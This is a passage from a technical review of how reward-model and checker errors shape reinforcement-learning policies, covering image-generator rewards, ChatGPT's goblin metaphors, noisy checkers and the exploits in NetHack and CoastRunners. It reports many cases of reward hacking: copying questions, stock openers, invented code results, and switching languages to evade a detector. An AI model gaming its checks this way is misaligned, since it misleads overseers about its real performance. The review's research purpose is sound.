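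Explicit rules make a reward easier to inspect, and some of the learned rules look questionable. In the set learned from HPSv3's preference data, the rule with the largest weight, 1.52, rewards realistic and sophisticated lighting, colours and atmosphere. Three rules against leaving out requested objects have a combined weight of only 0.62. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, prioritises atmosphere over "literal semantic accuracy, such as text fidelity or object counts" when a picture is much more attractive. An attractive picture of eight turtles could satisfy that rule even if the prompt specified six. The rules predict people's choices, so they can reproduce people's willingness to overlook a mistake in a beautiful picture. They also require 20 calls to the judge for every picture.

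### Combining preference with faithfulness

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger preference model, trained on about 5 million votes, by using it to train FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters. The reward kept rising, but picture quality soon stopped improving and then declined. Training only on a reward for faithfulness to the prompt did worse. That reward was the share of yes-or-no questions about the requested content that a judge answered "yes". The table shows how often another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original's, using the best saved version from each run.

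| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% |
| Preference only | 50.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% |
| With a penalty for unrequested content | 64.2% |

Training on faithfulness alone washed out detail and sometimes dropped the requested style or scenery. Adding faithfulness to the preference score worked better but encouraged the generator to make requested objects too obvious. Given a prompt for toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The penalty for unrequested content discouraged such additions. It was limited to prompts that seemed to require strict adherence, because applying it to every prompt also removed harmless background details and lowered the win rate to 60.5%.

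Ban and colleagues examined 205 of the remaining failures and found two recurring problems, unrequested garbled text and a drift towards photographic realism when the prompt asked for another style. They built detectors for both and tried two ways of using them. Rewarding pictures that passed the detectors gave a win rate of only 52.6%. The alternative was a veto:

z′ = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the normalised preference score and v is 1 if a relevant detector finds a problem. A picture with garbled text and a preference score of +1.5 gets a reward of 0, while one with a score of −0.5 still gets −0.5. Avoiding garbled text earns nothing extra, so the policy can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors. The veto gave a win rate of 63.5%, much better than the added reward but no better than the 64.2% without detectors.

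But the two versions failed on different prompts. Averaging their weights produced a generator with a win rate of 66.0%. In blind votes on the Arena leaderboard, it rated 69 points higher than the original FLUX.2-dev, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

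## ChatGPT's goblin metaphors and the Nerdy personality reward

Scoring errors also affect products with millions of users. From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly compared things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for matching ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality.

When a user chose the Nerdy personality, ChatGPT received a system prompt, instructions that come before the conversation. The prompt described the chatbot as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for "playful use of language". During reinforcement learning, one reward encouraged answers that suited this personality. That reward was therefore an alignment score, though OpenAI hasn't said how it was computed.

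### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not alarmed at the time, since a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

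The increase after GPT-5.4 was more noticeable. The user pants2 reported in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* seeing "goblin" or "gremlin" in more than half of conversations, in phrases such as "hiding exclusions like little goblins". OpenAI then broke the mentions down by personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

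### Comparing answers with and without the word

The system prompt alone might have explained the concentration, since it asks for playful language. To find out whether training had amplified the habit, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine outputs from reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared each reward's scores for outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with its scores for outputs containing neither word. Keeping the task the same matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, could lead to both goblins and high scores for unrelated reasons.

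The Nerdy reward stood out in the audit because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure is a share of datasets. It doesn't measure how strong the preference was or how many individual answers benefited, though some secondary accounts treat it as one or the other. For example, if the average difference in score were +0.01, +0.02 and +0.30 in three datasets and −0.05 in a fourth, the figure would be 75%.

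The audit also can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the style around it. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Comparing pairs of answers that differ only in the word would be a stricter test. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used nearly matched pairs to show that a reward model favoured answers containing "AI".

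No single high score was clearly a mistake. OpenAI notes that one "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and a person grading that answer for a playful, nerdy style might well have scored it highly too. The problem is the repetition across thousands of conversations, which a reward can't detect if it scores one answer at a time.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, it tracked creature words during training in samples with and without that prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers with creature words rose from 2% to 8%, the share of other answers with them would rise from about 0.05% to 0.2%. Most mentions would still come from Nerdy answers, even though the rate had quadrupled in both groups.

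The habit could spread directly, because the policy uses the same parameters under every prompt. OpenAI also describes a slower route, through the reuse of the model's outputs:

1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain a creature word.
2. The policy produces the word more often.
3. OpenAI uses some of the policy's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. A model that imitates those examples becomes more likely to use the word.

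The last step does not require the reward, because any model trained on the examples learns the habit from them, even if the developer has since corrected the reward.

OpenAI measured some of these links and inferred others:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Measured in the audit |
| The reward made the habit more common under the Nerdy prompt | Inferred from the audit and from the rise in mentions |
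| The habit also grew without the Nerdy prompt | Measured during training |
| Training on the Nerdy personality caused that growth | Inferred from the parallel rise |
| Fine-tuning data contained creature words | Measured, with many examples in GPT-5.5's data |
| Those examples strengthened the habit | Inferred |

OpenAI could test the inferred links directly by training the same model again without the reward, or without the examples, and counting how often it mentions goblins. It doesn't report having done this.

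The figures from actual use look less uniform than the figures from training. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives OpenAI's numbers for the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

Mentions rose about fortyfold under Nerdy but less than twofold under the default personality. Both sets of figures could be right. If most goblins in default conversations came from users asking about fantasy games, a large rise in goblin metaphors would raise the total much less. For example, if only 2 of every 100 default mentions were metaphors, a fortyfold increase would bring the metaphors to 80 and the total to 178, a rise of 78%. The prompts for Efficient and Professional may also have discouraged metaphors. However,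 OpenAI's post does not discuss the difference, and the table is weaker evidence of a general spread than the measurements during training.

### Experiments on the same links

Other researchers have since tested parts of this explanation on smaller models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training runs with a judge deliberately biased towards certain words, a format, a tone or self-praise. On both sets of prompts, the policy learned to exploit the biases towards words and self-praise. The policy trained with the word bias scored 44.4 on HealthBench, while one trained without any bias scored 47.4. The word-bias runs support the link OpenAI had to infer between a reward that favours a word and a policy that uses it more.

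However, the policy did not learn the preferred tone on one set of prompts or the preferred format on the other. The researchers suggest that it produced those behaviours too rarely to discover that they were rewarded. Goblin metaphors were presumably common enough, because the Nerdy prompt already encouraged whimsical language.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how goblin mentions trained under one system prompt spread to others. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that mentioned goblins, using one fixed system prompt per run. One of these prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under the training prompt and under other prompts. The table shows averages over three training prompts.

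| Goblin training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

(In the middle row, the left-hand figure is for the persona prompts that the other two rows used in training.)

When a model was trained only with a persona prompt, the habit stayed almost completely confined to that prompt. The same training made the habit spread widely if the model had already learned it without a system prompt. This fits OpenAI's account of reused outputs, because examples in general fine-tuning data could provide that earlier learning. It also suggests that reinforcing a habit under one personality isn't always enough to spread it.

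However, the experiment taught the habit by imitation, and its training was far more concentrated than ChatGPT's because every example contained a goblin. Zhao and colleagues also ran a test with rewards, in which a small model wrote code and a faulty grader accepted any solution that came with its own empty test. They trained the model only under a prompt describing an expert Python programmer. The model exploited the flaw in 49.8% of answers under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to exploit the reward.

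They attribute the difference between narrow and wide spread to how much a training prompt changes the model's usual character. For each prompt, they averaged the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts and measured the distance from the average without a system prompt. The greater the distance, the more the learned behaviour was confined to the training prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. After goblin training under "You are a helpful assistant", for instance, goblins appeared in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others.

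Penalising changes to the model's behaviour when it had no system prompt reduced the 39.4% rate to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. In the coding test, a similar penalty cut exploitation to 0.2% or less under every prompt and kept most of the improvement in correct solutions. It's unknown whether the same penalty would have contained the habit in a model as large as GPT-5.4, which was also trained with many other rewards.

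### Why ordinary tests missed it

The goblin metaphors increased gradually, and OpenAI contrasts them with faults that show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training metric. A goblin metaphor doesn't make an answer about insurance or software wrong, so a test of correctness doesn't detect it. To test for the habit, developers would have to count particular words over many conversations, and they would first have to guess which words to count. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

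Small tests can also miss the habit. Shortly before OpenAI's explanation, a LessWrong post called *goblin mode 24 hours later* tried to reproduce it. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked ten times what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post took the results as evidence against the habit being an artefact of training. But if 2% of a model's answers mention goblins, ten answers will contain none about 82% of the time. Most of the prompts also asked for a single word, which left no room for metaphors.

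In a comment on the post, a user who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour reported goblins in every other reply. The post mentions that they also appeared in traffic on LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. That is useful outside evidence that the habit existed, but it can't show what caused it.

### Why the repair missed GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 dropped. Retiring it removed the prompt that elicited most of the goblins but did not change the model's parameters. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out examples containing those words.

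OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality as an option, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality turned off. The increase is consistent with GPT-5.5 learning the habit from model outputs reused as training data, but it may also have trained on the faulty reward itself, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two effects.

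After employees noticed the goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the system prompt: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless clearly relevant. The instruction became public before the explanation was published. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that it appeared twice in files OpenAI had posted for Codex. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the goblins back.

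### Habits that are harder to count

The goblin metaphors did little harm beyond annoying some users, and OpenAI found them partly because they were odd. Outsiders can't rerun the audit because the rewards and training outputs are private. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest models, so there is little independent evidence on whether such habits have declined.

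A reward could spread a less conspicuous trait in the same way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists habits that a counselling chatbot developed while training on a preference reward, including restating the person's last message in longer, more clinical language. No single word identifies this habit, so a search like OpenAI's would not find it.

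The trait could also affect accuracy. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who fine-tuned five language models to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes could have serious consequences, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warmer models also agreed with false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so those tests didn't reveal the loss of accuracy. The experiment used fine-tuning instead of a reward, so a personality reward might not have the same effect.

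## Which scoring errors change the policy

Scoring errors had very different effects across the seven cases. Wrong relevance labels barely slowed ELLA's agents, but a chatbot stopped answering questions because one judge scored a stock phrase too highly. The table compares the main failures.

| Trained system | What the score judged | Error | What the policy learned | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
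| LEARN agent on task 14 | Whether action counts fit an instruction | Moving left scored as well as going down | The task, but more slowly | Comparison with an agent without the language reward |
| Game agents scored on video | Whether footage matched an instruction | Irrelevant footage scored well | Easy movements, including falls off cliffs | Maps of where agents earned rewards |
| Text-game agents | Whether an action was immoral | Missed harms and false alarms | To avoid only some harmful actions | Comparison with the games' own labels |
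| Chatbot scored on relevance | Similarity to the question | Copies of the question scored highest | To copy the question | Comparison of whole answers |
| Chatbot scored on facts | Truth and number of claims | Changing the subject cost nothing | To add true but less relevant facts | Win rates and reading the answers |
| Chatbot with an answer key | Match with the correct answer | Stock openers passed | To write only the opener | Very short responses and a jump in KL divergence |
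| Chatbots graded by rubric | Whether an answer met each criterion | Credit for missing content | Long answers that ranked lower overall | Stronger judges |
| Image generator | Match between a description and the prompt | A written number passed for a count | To write the number | Looking at the pictures |
| ChatGPT's Nerdy personality | Fit with a playful style | Creature words tended to raise the score | Goblin metaphors | Complaints and word counts |

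In every row, something other than the training reward revealed the problem. Most of the learned behaviours, such as repeating a prompt or stopping after the first line, were already easy for the policy. Theory explains why this ease matters as much as the size of the scoring error.

### How fast an output spreads

In the simplest version of Shang and colleagues' analysis, the pressure on an output (its probability times its advantage) is the rate at which training changes its logit, a number that rises and falls with the output's probability:

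d(logit of y)/dt = π(y) · A(y)

A common output with a small advantage can therefore grow faster than a rare output with a large one.

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a question. A is good, B is polished but off topic, and C is vague. The last two columns show how fast each logit changes when the reward model is correct and when it wrongly gives B a reward of 0.8.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Speed with correct rewards | Speed with B at 0.8 |
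|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.078 | 0.054 |
| B (off topic) | 0.30 | 0 | −0.066 | 0.102 |
| C (vague) | 0.60 | 0.2 | −0.012 | −0.156 |

With correct rewards, the average is 0.22 and only A scores above it. The error raises the average to 0.46, which shrinks A's advantage, and it also makes B's advantage positive. Because the policy produces B three times as often as A, B's logit grows almost twice as fast, even though A still has the higher score.

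A eventually becomes the most likely answer, but in a numerical solution of the equations, B's probability first rises to about 71%. A takes about 36 units of time to reach a probability of 50%, compared with about 10.5 when the rewards are correct. Recovery is slow because a rare answer has little influence on the update. Once C has almost disappeared, A's probability p grows at a rate of about 0.4 · p²(1 − p)², which is about 80 times slower when p is 1% than when it is 10%.

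The same error has almost no effect if B is rare. Suppose B starts with probability 0.001 and C with 0.899. With the wrong reward, A's logit grows at a rate of 0.072 and B's at only 0.0005. With correct rewards, A's rate is still 0.072 to three decimal places.

These results depend on several simplifications. Shang and colleagues consider a single prompt, a fixed set of outputs and very small training steps. They use exact averages where real training uses a few samples, and they leave out the KL penalty. The policy is a linear softmax, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the output's features. The short formula above also assumes that no two outputs share features. When they do, every output affects the others:

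d(logit of y)/dt = π(y)A(y)‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z)A(z)⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

Here φ(y) is the feature vector of output y, and the sum covers all other outputs z. Rewarding one output raises the logits of similar ones, so a rare output can become more likely because it resembles a common one that scores well.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort reward errors by their effect on the true reward:

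| Class | Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad output scores higher than the best one | Reward hacking |
| Harmful | A bad but common output scores above average and below the best | Training stalls around the bad output |
| Benign | A wrong score is still below the policy's starting average | The output loses probability anyway |
| Benign | The output is very improbable | Training hardly changes |
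| Beneficial | A mediocre but common output scores too low | Training reaches the best output sooner |

Kim and Seo's copied questions belong in the first row. The off-topic answer B belongs in the second, as does the robot that opened the wrong drawer, since successful attempts still scored slightly higher on average. A test that only checks whether the best output gets the highest score would miss both second-row errors.

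The three answers above can also illustrate the beneficial class of errors, which is the surprising one. Suppose B is a decent answer that deserves 0.8. The last column of speeds then comes from correct rewards, and the column beside it comes from a reward model that wrongly gives B a reward of 0. With this false negative, A reaches 50% after 10.5 units of time instead of 36. The policy's average true reward is lower than with correct rewards until about time 12, because the policy drops a decent answer before it has learned the best one, but it is higher afterwards.

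The benign classes of error also have limits. Giving the best output a low score does harm because training then makes that output rarer. Errors on improbable outputs are guaranteed to be benign only for a training run of limited length, and the longer the run, the rarer the output must be for the guarantee to hold.

An experiment with partial credit supports the idea that mediocre outputs can keep a policy from improving. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write responses that satisfied two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially met the two about equally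 often, both rewards tended to work. In some other cases, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, which is how often it scores the answer people prefer above the answers they reject. This treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the policy's current average reward.

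Suppose the average score is 0.46. If a reward model gives the preferred answer 0.50 and the rejected one 0.55, both ordinary ranking accuracy and harm-aware accuracy count an error. If it gives them 0.30 and 0.40, only ordinary ranking accuracy does. But the preferred answer is also below average in this case and will lose probability, so harm-aware accuracy can overlook harmful false negatives.

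To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would help, but its correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help, although the theory suggests it should. The classes are therefore more useful for explaining how an error can matter than for predicting the outcome of a real training run.

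### Random errors and the threshold J

Some checkers make mistakes at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a checker that accepts or rejects each answer, with error rates that depend only on whether the answer is correct. They summarise it in one number, known as Youden's index:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A checker that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so a correct answer receives 0.5 more reward on average than a wrong one.

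If J is positive, training favours correct answers, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. If J is zero, the rewards contain no information about correctness, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers. For GRPO, with a single correct and a single wrong way to answer, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

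J can be zero even when the checker's accuracy looks high. If 90% of a policy's answers are correct, a checker that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but it teaches the policy nothing.

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipping the checker's verdicts at random. The table shows the share of validation problems the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

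| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model clearly improved at every positive J, but at J = −0.1 it almost lost the ability to solve the problems. The theory also predicts that all runs with a positive J eventually reach the same accuracy. The experiment can't confirm this, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

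The prediction also applies only without a KL penalty, and these runs had none. With a penalty, the policy in Rad and colleagues' equations settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull towards the reference policy. A noisier checker generally weakens the reward's pull, so the policy can end up less accurate however long it trains.

### Are false positives worse?

The two rows with a J of 0.3 are the main evidence for Rad and colleagues' claim that false positives are especially dangerous. These rows differ by only 1.4 percentage points, for one model on one kind of task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, repeats the claim and cites the same experiment.

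The theory does not support a general rule either. Rad and colleagues say the result agrees with their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas favour the checker with only false positives, which did worse. The formulas predict that the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only 1/t if there are some.

The paper's equation for the rest of training gives a better explanation. GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ, which is small when rewards are rare. At the start, the model solved about 13% of the problems. The checker with only false negatives rewarded about 4% of all answers, so σ was about 0.19. The checker with only false positives rewarded about 74%, so σ was about 0.44. The equation therefore predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast with false negatives as with false positives.

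With groups of eight answers, as in the experiment, the ratio falls to about 1.25, because about 73% of groups contain no reward and the model learns nothing from them. These figures assume that every problem is equally hard. If the model had started with 87% of its answers correct, the same calculation would have favoured the checker with only false positives.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained models on Python problems with noisy rewards, and they conclude that their experiments do not establish a general preference between the two errors. In one series, they varied the false positive rate a and the false negative rate b separately, but applied each error to a whole group of answers at once. For answers that are simply right or wrong, three things can then happen:

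- With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), neither error occurs and the advantages are correct.
- With probability ab, both errors occur and every advantage changes sign.
- Otherwise, only one error occurs, all the answers get the same reward and the advantages are zero.

Swapping a and b changes none of these probabilities, so the series could not show which error is worse.

Plesner and colleagues' main experiments show that the arrangement of random errors matters too. With a perfect checker, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.900. Flipping the results for 10% of whole groups of answers reduced this to 0.891, while flipping all the test results for 10% of individual answers reduced it to 0.864. A flipped group usually averages out against correct groups, whereas a flipped answer changes the ranking within its group. Most of these comparisons rest on only a few runs. The experiments also drew the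 errors afresh each time, so a policy had no persistent error to exploit.

In the video-scored games, false positives did more damage than false negatives, but wrong states also far outnumbered right ones. The evidence supports caution about false positives in particular settings, but it doesn't show that they are always worse.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The policy can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, so the error's rate can change during training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the outcome.

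They trained two small language models on sums with long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect checker. The models answered about 20% of the sums correctly before training and about 90% after training with the fault-free checker. The exact figures in the table come from Gupta and Joshi, who report 85.6% for the fault-free checker.

| Fault in the checker | Result |
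|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects all correct answers in English | A longer delay |
| Accepts near misses | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

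The false negatives mostly delayed learning because the models could find another way to get a correct answer accepted. When the checker rejected English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. If a checker rejects every answer to some kind of question, the policy has no other way to get an answer accepted and can't learn to answer those questions.

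The two keywords had different effects because they came with different habits. A model that began with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum. A model that learned to write "python" produced a piece of code followed by an invented result, although nothing had run the code. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage

C(t) = average of A*(y) over outputs y that contain trigger t

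where A* is the advantage under a perfect checker. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average.

A repeat of the experiment used many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one usually made accuracy level off too early. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear. Rare phrases with a positive one could still spread because they appeared alongside correct answers, so errors on improbable outputs are not always harmless.

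The checker's error rate before training was a poor predictor of how well training went. In one test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side, there were fewer false positives, but training went worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. They suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

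### A judge that looks accurate

A judge can be accurate on average, with J well above zero, and still make an error that the policy can exploit. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the policy gets about 38% of questions right when it tries. Honest attempts then earn an average reward of 0.39. Suppose the judge also accepts a stock opener with no answer 67% of the time, about the average rate at which Qwen2.5 72B accepted such responses. The table shows what happens as the policy uses the opener more often.

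| Share of openers | Correct answers | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.39 | 94% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 19% | 0.53 | 64% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 4% | 0.64 | 39% | 0.32 |

The judge's rules never change, but its accuracy falls because the policy produces more of the responses that the judge scores wrongly. The reward rises throughout, and J stays positive while correct answers almost disappear.

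J doesn't predict this problem because two of its assumptions fail here. The first is that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but openers pass far more often than other wrong answers. The second is that training can directly raise the probability of correct answers, but a policy that doesn't know the answer can only attempt one, which earns 0.39 on average, or write the opener, which earns 0.67.

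Which behaviour the policy learns depends partly on how quickly it gets better at the questions. A correct answer earns 0.95 on average, so training also rewards that improvement. If the policy's honest attempts were right more than about 69% of the time, they would earn more than the opener. But the opener earns its reward from the start of training because it needs no skill.

Gupta and Joshi, surveying the wider literature, similarly conclude that whether the policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. In one experiment they review, by Zhang and colleagues, incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs and inflated the training reward. The policy didn't learn to exploit these errors over 800 steps, and its accuracy on new problems was unaffected. In another, by Li and colleagues, five of ten training runs against the same kind of judge collapsed,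 mostly into empty responses, so chance can also decide whether a policy finds an error. The evidence is narrow, however, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

A weaker KL penalty can also increase the damage from an exploitable error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss of true reward can grow exponentially as the reward error grows and the penalty weakens. For example, an undeserved reward of 0.3 multiplies an output's odds by about 20 when the penalty coefficient is 0.1, and by about 400 when it is 0.05. The paper also proves that averaging many reward models removes the problem if their errors cancel out, but not if the models share the same error.

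### Motif and the hallucinated oracle

A policy can also learn unwanted behaviour when the reward model works reasonably well. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a game set in a dungeon full of monsters. They asked a language model, Llama 2 70B, which of two on-screen messages was the better sign of progress, and trained a reward model on its choices. The reward model favoured messages such as "The door opens." Agents trained only on this reward explored, fought monsters and survived longer than agents trained only on the game's score.

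In one task, the environment gave an additional reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues report that the agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts with both rewards, although a later account gives 40%. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations.

The agent almost never left the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which made it hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle. The environment's check relied on appearance, so it recorded a success.

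This false positive came from a flaw in the task's own check. Agents trained on the task reward alone did not discover the flaw, probably because they had almost no chance of surviving for thousands of turns and eating the right corpse. In Shang and colleagues' terms, the error was benign for those agents because they almost never produced the behaviour it rewarded. The learned reward taught the agent to survive, which made the exploit possible.

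Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward led to reasonable behaviour on its own but the combination did not. When they reworded the language model's instructions with little change in meaning, the new agent went down into the dungeon to look for the real oracle. When they instead stopped counting success during hallucination, agents still did well, though they succeeded less often.

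Changing either reward could therefore stop the exploit, so a successful repair does not by itself show which one was wrong. The individual scores show that the error was in the check, which gave reward for an oracle that was not there, while the learned reward was given for signs of exploration and survival that had really occurred.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour in AI systems, includes the hallucinating agent and a similar case with no learned reward model. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained on the game's own score circled a lagoon, hitting three targets that kept reappearing. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

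## Checks that can detect a misjudging reward model

In most of the seven cases, researchers found the scoring error by studying a policy that had already learned from it. Developers can also test the reward model before training or monitor the policy during training. Testing before training can prevent the unwanted behaviour, but developers have to guess what the policy will produce. Later checks can use the policy's actual outputs.

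### Before training: change one feature

The simplest early check is to change one feature of an output and see whether the score changes as it should. The reversed game footage, the medical answers with their content deleted and the pictures with and without defects were tests of this kind. SynRel's pairs were less informative because they also differed in length.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrite the results to remove the exaggeration. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

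They used two measures:

skew = (1/N) · Σ 1[Δs_i > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) · Σ | 1[Δs_i > 0] − h_i |

Here Δs_i is the exaggerated version's score minus the plain version's, and h_i is 1 if at least two of three human judges preferred the exaggerated version and 0 otherwise. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the version it scores higher differs from the one most judges preferred.

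A high skew is not necessarily an error. The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually liked lists too, so miscalibration was only about 15% for lists, compared with above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

A matching skew can also hide disagreement between a reward model and people. If the reward model prefers the flattering answer in 50 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree about every pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a milder version of this in four reward models, which preferred flattery about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. Language models acting as judges preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

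Some of these preferences were already in the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on pairs that labelled the exaggerated version as worse cut the average difference between the models' skew and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' individual verdicts improved much less, with miscalibration falling from 39.4% to 32.5%.

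Scoring the pairs takes little compute, but the human comparison requires 300 judgements per feature. The rewrites are also imperfect. In one published example, the longer version of an answer about exercise adds information rather than padding, by recommending 30 minutes a day. The main limitation is that the test covers only features that somebody thought to include.

### Searching for biases nobody listed

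Strong reward models still have biases that a check against a fixed list would miss. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five such models and found the familiar preferences for length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found that scores depended on the order of the answers and on writing styles typical of particular language models.

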